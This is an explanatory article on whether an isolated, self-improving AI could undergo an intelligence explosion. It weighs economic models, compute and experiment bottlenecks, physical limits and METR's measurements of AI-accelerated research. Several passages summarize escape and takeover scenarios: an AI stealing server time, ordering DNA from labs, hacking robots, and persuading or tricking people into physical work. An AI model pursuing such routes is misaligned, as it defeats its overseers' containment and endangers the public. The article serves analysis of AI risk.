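# Physical and material limits on a self-improving AI with no access to the world

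## What is a "brain in a jar" AI, and what does it lack?

An isolated AI, also called a "brain in a jar", can compute but cannot act on the physical world. It might prove theorems, write programs or draw up plans for a factory, but it could not lay a cable or replace a burnt-out chip. The idea comes up mostly in discussions of recursive self-improvement, a process in which an AI helps build a better AI, which then helps build the next. If this process keeps speeding up and carries AI far beyond human ability, the result is called an intelligence explosion. Researchers disagree about whether an isolated AI could undergo one, and about what it could then do to the world while still isolated.

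The software half of the process has begun. *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, announced that Claude was leading 26% of its research and development on models. "Leading" here means that Claude can do most of a given task from a high-level instruction while people supervise. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that Anthropic's benchmark scores rose in one year by about as much as they would earlier have risen in two. METR attributed 80% of the speed-up to AI help with code. It called the figure very uncertain, and Anthropic, which commissioned the report, redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful. Some companies count any feedback from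 an AI on how to improve a model as self-improvement, while others count only fully autonomous work.

### Good's argument

The argument for an intelligence explosion goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), Good wrote that people could have a good enough machine design a better one, and that an "explosion" would then follow. Later writers quote the version in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided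 it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

Those steps cover designing a machine but not building it. Before the second machine can design a third, somebody has to make its parts, assemble them, switch it on and test whether it works. The argument therefore depends on one more premise, that whoever has the design can get the machine built quickly and cheaply enough for the next round to start.

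Good never stated that premise, though he came close several times. He expected the first machine to be extremely expensive, and estimated that simulating all the neurons of a brain at ten dollars each might cost a hundred billion dollars. He thought its neural network would need proper connections to input and output before it could learn from experience. He also considered a machine that refused to design its own replacement, and answered that it could still improve itself little by little "by acquiring new equipment", but someone would have to deliver that equipment. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) has people teach the machine its own construction and then ask it to design a larger and more economical one. He again goes straight from the request to an explosion in science.

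The gap was wider in Good's day than it is now. He pictured the machine as physical circuitry, perhaps with a tiny radio transmitter and receiver in many of its artificial neurons, so a better machine needed more and better parts. A present-day AI model is a very large set of numbers that general-purpose chips process, and an improved model can often run on the same chips as the old one. Building a program is mostly writing and training it, so Good's argument is stronger when the improvements are to software.

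### The exchange between Chollet and Yudkowsky

In 2017 François Chollet, creator of the deep-learning library Keras, attacked the whole theory in his essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who had been writing about self-improving AI since the 1990s, answered it passage by passage that year in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, published by his organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

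Chollet first objected to the theory's picture of intelligence as a "brain in jar" that its makers could improve without limit whatever its situation. He held that intelligence is always one part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment and a culture. A child who grows up outside human society does not develop human abilities. Chollet compared tuning the brain alone to trying to raise a factory's output by speeding up the conveyor belt. If one part of a system improves itself, the other parts become bottlenecks.

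Yudkowsky replied that he knew of no major technical figure in the field, including himself and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who claimed that problem-solving could go on independently of its environment. He mainly argued that needing some experience of the world does not mean a learner needs a great deal of it, or needs three decades rather than three days to get it. His favourite example was AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself and surpassed all human players in three days.

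Yudkowsky guessed that if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster, with computers to work on but no new experiments in physics or biology, AI might progress 50 times faster. That would mean losing 95% of the speed-up. If today's researchers instead had processors a thousand times faster, he guessed that the gain would be at most a factor of five. In economists' terms, he was treating thought and computing as partial complements. Inputs are complements if more of one is of little use without the other, and substitutes if one can replace the other. Much of the disagreement about isolated AI is over whether intelligence and hardware are complements or substitutes.

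Chollet was right that a self-improving system depends on things outside it. Yudkowsky did not dispute that, and he was right that dependence by itself doesn't limit how fast the system can improve. Neither man measured how much hardware, outside data and human labour each round of improvement takes. AlphaGo Zero doesn't provide that measurement, because the rules of Go fit inside a computer. The program could practise in a perfect copy of its whole world, and it did so on chips that people had made.

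The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017), in *On the impossibility of intelligence explosion*, took a position between them. He agreed with Chollet that the individuals who changed history rarely did it by intelligence alone. But he thought that scientific progress does accelerate, because scientists turn each advance into tools for the next. Quantum physics, for example, helped engineers build better computers, and computer simulations now help physicists. This is a real case of recursive improvement, but every step depends on laboratories and factories.

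### Being clever and getting things done

The exchange between Chollet and Yudkowsky mixed the question of how intelligent the system can become with the question of how much it can do. Chollet was addressing the second when he wrote that exceptional intelligence does not by itself bring "proportionally exceptional power over your circumstances". Yudkowsky replied that *Homo sapiens* is surrounded by powerful artifacts that less intelligent species could not understand.

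The retort is a good one against anybody who thinks intelligence counts for little, but it is weaker evidence about a brain in a jar, because people had hands, large populations and thousands of years to make those artifacts. Yudkowsky had himself pointed out in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that whatever share of humanity's lead over chimpanzees comes from greater numbers or from writing cannot also count as a return on better brains. His 2017 examples of what a superhuman mind might do also depend on more than intelligence. He suggested it could "eat" the Internet or the stock market, which needs a network connection, or work out how proteins fold and put new biological systems to use, which needs a laboratory.

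A system could in principle be far cleverer than any person and still accomplish very little if nothing it works out ever reaches the outside world. A cleverer system makes better use of whatever access it has, and a system that can obtain more chips may become cleverer. But evidence about how clever a system is isn't automatically evidence about what it can accomplish, or vice versa.

### Four degrees of access

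How much a system can do depends on what connects it to the rest of the world. We assume in every case that it can rewrite its own software on the computers it occupies.

At one extreme, a "brain in a jar" AI has no output at all. Developers could bury the computers under a dozen metres of concrete, and the AI would then be "safe, but useless", as Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put it on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, under *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?* Such a system might still get smarter. Good suggested in his 1959 paper that an automaton that could tell when it had found a better way to classify its experiences could reward itself, and so improve without any outward response. But every physical limit would still apply. The AI would have only the chips it started with, the data already on its disks, and electricity for as long as its owners chose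 to supply it.

The phrase "brain in a jar" fits both a sealed system and one whose answers people read. The second has an advantage because it can affect the world through its readers, for example by giving them a chip design or advice on how to fix a cooling pump. In 1962, Good called such machines oracles and expected them to make useful political and economic suggestions. But people have to read the answer, believe it and decide to act on it, and the work then goes at the speed of ordinary engineering.

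An AI with a network connection is already partly out of the jar. Yudkowsky's 2013 scenario for a fast intelligence explosion starts with such an AI. It rewrites its software and buys or steals time on other people's servers, so it can grow without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory. Later it emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, some of which deliver within 72 hours, and uses the resulting proteins to make molecular machinery. Yudkowsky thought the right picture was an entire fast-thinking civilisation in a box with slow Internet access. The AI is limited by the existing stock of chips, the money or deception it needs to get access to them, and the turnaround time of whoever does the physical work. On the same book website, *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?* adds other channels, including hacking robots and persuading a couple of assistants who have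 access to a biology laboratory. These channels make it hard to believe that a connected AI would have no way to act, but listing them doesn't show how much work it could do through them in a week or a year.

Finally, people may give the system control of actuators, which are devices that turn a signal into physical action, such as robot arms, valves and vehicles. Good's 1962 essay also includes this case, with simple robots whose "brains" are in the main machines and stay in constant contact with their bodies. The system is then limited by the number of machines, what they can handle, how fast they move and how long it takes to make more. Control of some machines also falls well short of self-sufficiency, the point at which AI systems and their machines could maintain and multiply themselves if every human died.

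### What a running system uses up

All four kinds of system have running needs, including the one under the concrete. The number of chips, their speed and how long they run determine the system's compute, the amount of calculation available to it. The chips need a steady supply of electricity and turn nearly all of it into heat, so they also need cooling. Parts wear out, and someone has to find and replace the failed ones. A system that is still learning needs data, and if the data does not yet exist, someone has to take measurements to get it. All of this costs money, which a system with no output cannot earn, and money only helps if people will accept it in exchange for goods and work.

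These needs affect self-improvement as much as survival. Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, told Live Science for *Could AI ever build itself?* that an AI cannot recursively improve itself unless it can also enhance its own training and hardware, and test the results exhaustively in real-world settings. He called the idea of AIs generating better and better AIs by themselves "nonsense", which seems too strong. The same article describes A-Evolve-Training, an AI system that spent four rounds trying out training techniques on a language model with 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). It used the results of each round to adjust its approach to the next, and the model's scores rose modestly with no change to the hardware. Bentley's conditions look more like requirements for continuing to improve than for starting.

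### Three loops

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three loops through which AI could speed up the development of better AI. In the first, AI improves the software, including its algorithmic efficiency, so that reaching a given level of ability takes less compute. In the second, AI designs chips that each do more calculation. In the third, AI and robots produce more chips, taking over everything from mining the raw materials to running the factories. Each loop has a built-in delay that sets a minimum generation time, the time it takes to get from one AI to its successor.

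| Loop | Physical work in each round | Main delay |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | None beyond running the chips already in place | About three months to train a new leading model; less for smaller adjustments |
| Better chip designs | Hardware experiments, refitting factories, making the new chips | Many months |
| More chips | Mining, transport, building factories and running them | Years |

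Forethought counts chip design as "virtual" because the work is mostly thinking, but the same paper says that hardware experiments have to take place in the physical world. A new design also adds no compute until a factory has made the chips. An isolated AI could do much of the thinking in the second loop, but it could complete only the software loop.

It is also the loop that most people have in mind. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, quotes a 2008 definition of recursion as what happens when people give an AI the problem "redesign your own cognitive algorithms". The definition does not mention chips. Lambert thinks this kind of self-improvement is real but will not produce a sudden takeoff. Opinions on its strength vary a lot. Forethought gives roughly even odds that the software loop could keep accelerating by itself, and about 90% that all three loops together could, leaving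 aside human obstacles such as regulation. The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, calculates that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

If the software loop does fall short, growth can continue, but more slowly. Yudkowsky illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 neutrons in the next generation, so the reaction grew. About 0.6% of those neutrons came late, from the slow breakdown of fission products. Without them, the average would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died away. Because growth depended on these late neutrons, the reaction rate took two minutes to double. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to reach 1.0006, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky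 suggested that the time needed to build new sensors and manipulators might slow an AI in the same way. Similarly, if software gains fade without a steady supply of new chips, AI progress can still compound, but only as fast as people or machines can build chip factories.

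## How far could it improve on the computers it already has?

Suppose that an isolated AI keeps the same chips and the electricity stays on, so every improvement has to come from better software. This is like Fermi's reactor with no late neutrons, and the question is whether each round of software gains can set off a larger one. Researchers have mostly studied this with equations from the economics of innovation, which describe how quickly people find new ideas and how much harder the next idea is to find.

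### From research to explosion

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from an equation for research progress that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, which for AI means algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is how fast it improves. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, so doubling their number less than doubles their output. The term β is greater than 0, because people find the easy ideas first. The exponent on A is therefore below 1, so with a fixed number of researchers, the percentage gain in A shrinks from year to year.

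AI changes this because a more efficient AI also supplies more researchers. If AI does all the research, then labour equals compute times efficiency, or L = C × A. Double the efficiency, and the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives:

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

Because compute is fixed, δ × C^λ is a constant, and how efficiency grows depends on the exponent 1+λ−β. The exponent exceeds 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, meaning the extra researchers from each improvement more than make up for ideas getting harder to find. The growth rate then rises as efficiency rises, and the solution goes to infinity at a finite date. If λ equals β, growth is exponential. If λ is less than β, efficiency keeps rising, but its percentage growth rate falls.

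Small differences in the exponent matter a lot. Suppose efficiency is initially tripling each year. Steady tripling would multiply it by 243 in five years, but an exponent of 0.8 would multiply it by only about 41. With an exponent of 1.2, it would rise about 38,000-fold in four years and reach infinity about seven months later. Ord isn't sure anybody in the field expects a real quantity to do this. The equation must stop describing the world before efficiency becomes infinite, though it could fit well for a long way before that.

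The equation is also more modest than the phrase "intelligence explosion" suggests, because the number of AI researchers explodes while each remains only as good as a human one. Ord treats this as something of a lower bound, because the AI could also spend effort on becoming more intelligent. But the equation leaves out experiments and assumes that AI does all of the research from the beginning.

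### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, drop the assumption that AI does all the research and try to put numbers on the loop. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating with no growth in human labour, training compute or any other outside input. They work with elasticities, where an elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Their condition is that three of them multiply to more than 1:

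return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

The return to research (λ/β in Jones's notation) is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. One widely used estimate is that efficiency triples every year. The leading companies' staff and experimental computing have also been roughly tripling every year, so the return is about 1.

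Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Across existing models, those trained with 2.7 times as much compute score about 6.5 points higher. They assume that better algorithms are worth as much as the equivalent extra compute, so a 2.7-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency would also add about 6.5 points.

Nobody has measured the remaining term directly, so the paper calculates how large it would have to be for the product to exceed 1. Research effort would have to rise by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%, for each extra point of capability. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research more than about 15% more productive.

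They estimate that the actual figure is 9%. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers any faster. In 2026, engineers at Anthropic reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a 9% gain for each point compounds to about a fourfold gain. The strength of the whole loop is then 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.59, so it would have to be about 1.7 times stronger to sustain itself.

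That figure could be wrong in either direction. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would give a loop strength between 0.14 and 0.28 in the same calculation. On the other hand, some estimates have algorithmic efficiency rising tenfold a year rather than threefold. If research effort still only triples, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, which the 9% estimate already exceeds. But research effort may be growing faster too, which would imply a lower return. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had risen 100-fold in six months.

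The 9% figure is less certain than the trend. Moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did, so the 9% is an average over a period when the true figure was probably rising.

In this model, a loop with a strength below 1 multiplies the steady growth in capability from outside inputs by 1/(1 − loop strength), so a strength of 0.59 makes progress about 2.4 times as fast. A company that hires people and buys chips every year gets the full speedup. It also has further loops, since better models bring in revenue that pays for more compute. An isolated AI with the same loop has no growing inputs to amplify, so it keeps improving, but by a smaller percentage each year.

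Full automation would make the loop stronger. Once AI does all the research, doubling efficiency doubles research labour, as in Ord's substitution, and the outcome depends only on the return to research. The best guess for that return is 1, which is exactly the border between fading out and exploding, so it's hard to forecast either outcome confidently.

### Experiments need chips too

AI researchers have to test their ideas, mostly by training models and seeing how they perform. In a sealed data centre, the researchers would themselves be AIs, competing with their experiments for the same chips. If thinking can substitute for experiments, a large enough number of researchers could manage with few experiments, but if the two are complements, the researchers would end up waiting for results.

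*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) adds experimental compute to a Jones-style equation. It combines compute with labour through a standard formula in which one number, the elasticity of substitution, sets how easily either input can replace the other. The inputs are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. At 0, they are useful only in fixed proportions.

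Take an elasticity of 0.5 and give the two inputs equal weight. The formula then reduces to:

research effort = 2 ÷ (1/compute + 1/labour)

With one unit each of labour and compute, research effort is 1. Ten times as much labour raises it to 1.8. With unlimited labour, the term 1/labour disappears and research effort reaches 2. An infinite number of AI researchers on fixed compute would therefore only double the pace of research, even if they never duplicated each other's work. The doubling would happen only once, while ideas kept getting harder to find.

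The answer depends heavily on the elasticity. The table gives research effort for several values, starting from 1, as labour grows but compute does not.

| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 17 | 512 |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | No limit |

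Every value below 1 puts a ceiling on research effort. Whitfill and Wu show that an explosion would then require each advance to make the next so much easier that progress would explode even with a constant number of human researchers. They find this fairly implausible. But a ceiling of 512 is very different from a ceiling of 2. An AI that sped up its research a hundredfold before getting stuck would have changed a great deal, even though compute was strictly a bottleneck.

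To estimate the elasticity, Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, a total of 27 company-years. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over that time. If companies responded by using far more compute per employee, compute and labor are probably good substitutes. This method gave the estimate of 2.58 in the last row of the table, which would leave a software explosion possible.

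Their other model counts experiments instead of raw compute. Realistic tests of new ideas grow with the leading AI models, so a company can own far more chips than before and still run no more tests at the scale it cares about. The estimated elasticity in this model was −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The same data therefore support an explosion if the scarce input is compute, and no explosion if it is large experiments.

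The data are too limited to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for each company's research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. In effect, they assumed that the number of large experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The research group Epoch AI later estimated that 90% of OpenAI's 2024 research and development compute went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. The first estimate is also fragile, because it fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices in another way. That change moves it from above 1 to below 1, though they describe the result as qualitatively similar.

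An isolated AI might work around the problem by learning more from small experiments. If results from training runs a thousandth of full size carry over reliably to full-size runs, the same chips allow a thousand times as many tests. Better judgement about which tests to run would also let the AI learn more from the same chips.

Some evidence suggests this would be difficult. Gundlach and colleagues, whose work Cunningham and colleagues discuss, found that past algorithmic progress amounted to a gain of about 2.5 times a year at the largest scales but only 1.5 times at small ones. Some algorithmic ideas seem to help only on bigger computers. In the extreme case, better algorithms raise capability until there is too little compute to use them, and then add nothing more until new chips arrive. Cunningham and colleagues sensibly reply that researchers may have found large-scale algorithms because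 they kept getting larger computers. An AI with a fixed stock of chips would have every reason to look for algorithms that suit those chips. But nobody has tested this by holding a leading laboratory's compute fixed for a few years.

AI agents also seem to run out of ideas sooner than people do, at least on one task. METR had agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found cheap improvements early on, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, while human contributors kept finding gains at a cost of around $2,500 for each 1%. Even very good agents may speed up only part of the work. If two processes each use half of the compute in training and AI reduces one's use to zero, overall efficiency only doubles. Further gains then have to come from the other process.

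### Why a minimum training time matters

The equations above treat improvement as continuous, as though each tiny gain in efficiency instantly helped to produce the next. Ord points out that improvement comes in rounds, because an AI's successor cannot help until it has been trained. He compares this to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the howl rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to cross the gap. For AI, each step may last months.

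This delay is the generation time, and Ord's theorem says exactly when growth in rounds can reach infinity by a finite date. It has two conditions:

- The generation times of all the rounds, continued for ever, add up to a finite total.
- The gains from all the rounds add up to more than any limit.

Each round of self-improvement adds a finite amount of ability, so ability can become infinite in a finite time only if infinitely many rounds fit into that time. If they do, and the total gain has no upper limit, ability passes every finite level before the time is up.

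In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, imagined AIs doing research that doubles the speed of computers in two years. The AIs then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on. The times add up to four years, at which point computing speed would be infinite. Ord shows that speed could still become infinite in a finite time if the gains shrank from round to round, provided that they shrank slowly enough and the rounds got shorter quickly enough.

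A minimum generation time breaks the first condition. If every round takes at least three months, which is about what Forethought gives for training a new leading model, there can be at most 40 rounds in a decade. Forty finite gains make a finite total, however large each one is, so the curve can't have a vertical asymptote.

Growth can still be extremely steep. If each three-month round doubled efficiency, it would rise 16-fold in a year and about a million-fold in five. If the gains got bigger from round to round, growth would be faster than any exponential but still wouldn't reach infinity in finite time. The minimum training time is therefore a strong argument against a literal singularity but a weak one against a dangerous speed-up. Ord himself notes that even running at ten times the human pace would fit a decade of progress into each year.

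Ord thinks growth will most likely go through several phases. As AI takes over more of the research, the rounds of improvement get shorter and the growth rate climbs. When the rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes a fast exponential, and later it flattens out as the AI approaches some ceiling. Some kinds of improvement have very short rounds. For example, an AI can take only seconds to rewrite the software that manages its own prompts and tools. But that software is a small part of what makes a model good at research, and Ord expects the gains from rewriting it to run out quickly if nothing else changes.

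The theorem also shows that whether growth would reach infinity depends on how gains and generation times behave at every stage, and measurements over a few years cover only the beginning. A loop strength below 1, such as 0.59, is therefore evidence against an explosion, and one above 1 would be evidence for it, but neither would be decisive.

### How much room there is

Even a very strong self-improvement loop eventually reaches a limit. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a self-described rough note for Forethought, estimates how far away the limits are. It measures the distance in effective compute, which counts a tenfold gain in efficiency as ten times as many chips.

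For software, they start with the human brain and estimate that a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 calculations. GPT-6 did not yet exist when they wrote, so they assumed that it would repeat the jump in training compute from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and need about 10^29. That is 100,000 times as much as a person needs, which suggests that software could become at least that many times more efficient.

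The brain is probably not the best possible learner, though. People spend little of their lives in concentrated study, much of what they learn from is poor material, and evolution had to build brains out of living cells by blind search. The note adds between four and twelve orders of magnitude to account for this, which brings the total to between nine and seventeen. The midpoint is the headline figure of about 13. More than half of that figure comes from guessing how much better than a brain a learning system could be, so it is the least certain number in the whole calculation.

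The estimate for chip technology rests more on physics. Epoch AI thinks present methods leave room for about 200 times as many calculations per joule. Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, ultimately allows about 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule. At around ten erasures for each low-precision calculation, a perfect conventional chip could do about 3 × 10^19 calculations per joule, a few million times the roughly 10^13 that today's chips manage. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, might go further.

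Energy sets the upper limit on chip production. AI chips used between 0.1% and 0.3% of the world's electricity at the time, and Davidson and colleagues suppose this share could rise 100-fold. Solar power on Earth could increase the total energy supply about 3,000-fold. Combined, these increases give a factor of 300,000, or about five orders of magnitude, and capturing the sun's entire output would add about nine more. An isolated AI could not achieve these gains, just as it could not achieve those from better chip designs.

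If the numbers are roughly right, software accounts for 13 of the 24 orders of magnitude available on Earth. Software gains of threefold a year would use up those 13 orders in about 27 years, and tenfold gains would take 13 years. An isolated AI is therefore much more likely to be slowed by diminishing returns or a shortage of experiments than by this limit. Reaching the limit would not make it good at everything, because some abilities may depend on feedback that no amount of calculation can supply.

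### What the companies' own data show

Naam thinks the self-improvement loop is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself, and in September 2026 cited OpenAI's figures on how its models do real research tasks as evidence. The models succeeded without human help on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. The longest tasks they could complete 80% of the time would take a person roughly 15 minutes, compared with three hours for Claude Mythos Preview on METR's benchmark of coding tasks. Naam also cited a chart from Anthropic in which Claude collaborates on or leads more than 90% of research and development tasks but completes none entirely by itself.

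This is good evidence that research could not yet run without people, which matters a lot for an AI sealed in a data centre today. It's weaker evidence about how strong the loop would be once AI could do whole projects. His figure means a loop strength of 0.1 to 0.2, which in Cunningham's calculation would correspond to AI having made researchers 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive. That is well below what Anthropic's engineers report but close to the lower end of METR's survey. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued for a higher figure. Anthropic's staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and if the new code was as good as the old, then by standard economic models coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's output. Others at METR disagreed with Kwa.

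Two months after Naam wrote, METR published the most detailed outside look at the question so far, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It is the source of the estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. METR staff spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. They estimated the speed-up in benchmark scores since October 2025 at 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that this didn't come from faster growth in training compute.

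The estimate depends on the method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's cautions that the benchmarks favour tasks whose answers are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison.

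METR's numbers give a rough estimate of the loop's strength. If AI is responsible for 80% of the acceleration, as METR guesses, then AI has sped up progress to about 1.7 times its earlier pace. In Cunningham's model, that takes a loop strength of about 0.4, or about 0.24 if we use the 1.4 figure instead. These estimates are imprecise because they assume that AI contributed nothing before October 2025 and that its full effect has already appeared. But they suggest that the loop is stronger than Naam thought, and the pace can double without a self-sustaining loop.

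The result also comes from a company that was still adding compute. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but ordinary growth continued throughout, as did the supply of human researchers. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, though it changed its mind several times during the work and had little confidence in the conclusion. These findings don't show how long the gains would have lasted if Anthropic had stopped receiving chips in October 2025.

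Some people read the report as a sign that much more is coming. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarized METR's view that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself, but that the pace could by default increase further. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and wrote that it is hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Even if that extrapolation is right, it gives only the date of full automation, and whether progress then keeps accelerating on fixed hardware still depends on the return to research and on the experiments.

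In informal polls cited in the assessment, Anthropic employees said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had said a few months earlier about Claude Mythos 5. METR trusts this number very little. If research output really had doubled while capability rose by no more than four and a half points on the ECI, the loop would already have passed Cunningham's threshold of 15% per point. An individual's sense of working faster is a poor guide to a whole company's output, but a careful measurement of the productivity gain would be more informative than most of the modelling.

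### A different kind of AI

All these estimates extrapolate from large language models, the kind of AI the leading companies now build. Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain's learning algorithms might work in AI, predicts in *Foom & Doom 1* that language models will never reach superintelligence and that a much simpler kind of AI will. He guesses that running such a system with human-level ability at human speed would take about one gaming graphics chip, and that one chip would also be enough to train it from scratch. He thinks getting from the first version that looks at all impressive to superintelligence might take between zero and 30 person-years of research. He contrasts this with the millions of person-years that the same stretch takes in the scenario *AI 2027*.

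Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. The cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, and the instructions for building it have to fit in a fairly small genome. Relatively little evolution separates us from the ancestors we share with chimpanzees. Yet people with this same brain design invented farming, science and rockets, none of which our ancestors needed on the savannah. Byrnes concludes that a fairly simple learning algorithm makes all this possible, and that people haven't found it yet.

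The brain proves that general intelligence can run on far less power and data than a language model uses, but not that the algorithm is easy to find or would run well on our chips. Byrnes admits that very profitable technologies rarely stay undiscovered for years and then arrive all at once, but he compares the missing algorithm to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem that was still open when he wrote, despite a million-dollar prize. Naam notes that AI has since produced a proof that settles another famous problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, so language models may be more useful in the search for the algorithm than Byrnes expects.

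His hardware figure is also hard to reconcile with Forethought's. A gaming chip that does about 10^14 calculations per second would need around 300 years to perform the 10^24 that Davidson and colleagues assign to a human lifetime of learning. One chip would be enough only if the brain does far less useful calculation than they suppose. Byrnes believes this and argues for it elsewhere, but nobody knows enough about the cortex to say who is right.

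If he is right, fixed hardware would hardly hold an isolated AI back. Its data centre would already have many thousands of times the computing power that the new algorithm needed, and the AI would have to find the algorithm only once. We can't use past rates of progress in language models to estimate how likely that is, because they measure the improvement of a different kind of system.

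## What could it learn without experiments?

An isolated AI with all the computing power it could use would still need facts about the world. Two pieces from 2008 take opposite views on how much thinking alone can achieve.

In his essay "Thinkism", Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, used that word for the belief that greater intelligence is enough to solve problems. He argued that no AI could work out how to build working fusion in a day by thinking about all the past experiments on nuclear fission. It also couldn't find out how cells age by reading all the biology ever published, because much of the necessary data doesn't exist yet. Experiments on living things also take months or years, however fast the experimenter thinks. Kelly expected that the physical world would often limit how fast AI could invent things.

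Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* makes the opposite case, that a better mind might need far less experience than people do. Stars begin to flicker in a pattern, and an unusually intelligent human race realises that it is receiving pictures, years apart. By thinking hard about each one, people work out the physics of the universe that sent them and discover that they live in a simulation. Yudkowsky then claims that a superintelligence watching webcam video of a falling apple would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. He later made the same point about experience against Chollet.

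An AI could consider a theory without being able to tell whether it is true. For an apple falling near the ground, the predictions of Newton's theory and general relativity differ by around one part in a billion. A webcam picture a thousand pixels high shows the apple's position to about one part in a thousand, so no amount of thinking about three frames would show which theory is right. The AI would need a different measurement, such as the slow drift in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had recorded long before Einstein explained it. Yudkowsky is right that an AI could learn a lot from a little data, but the data has to be relevant to the question. His characters also have to act on the outside world to escape, by getting into their makers' version of the Internet and tricking somebody into mixing vials of protein.

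### Problems that need no laboratory

Kelly's argument hardly applies to mathematics, where AI settled several famous problems in 2026 without measuring anything. One of them was the invariant subspace problem. Every linear transformation of a finite-dimensional complex space has at least one line whose points all stay on that line. Mathematicians wanted to know whether something similar is true in a Hilbert space, an infinite-dimensional version of ordinary space that still has lengths and angles. The precise question was whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some closed subspace, other than zero and the whole space, into itself.

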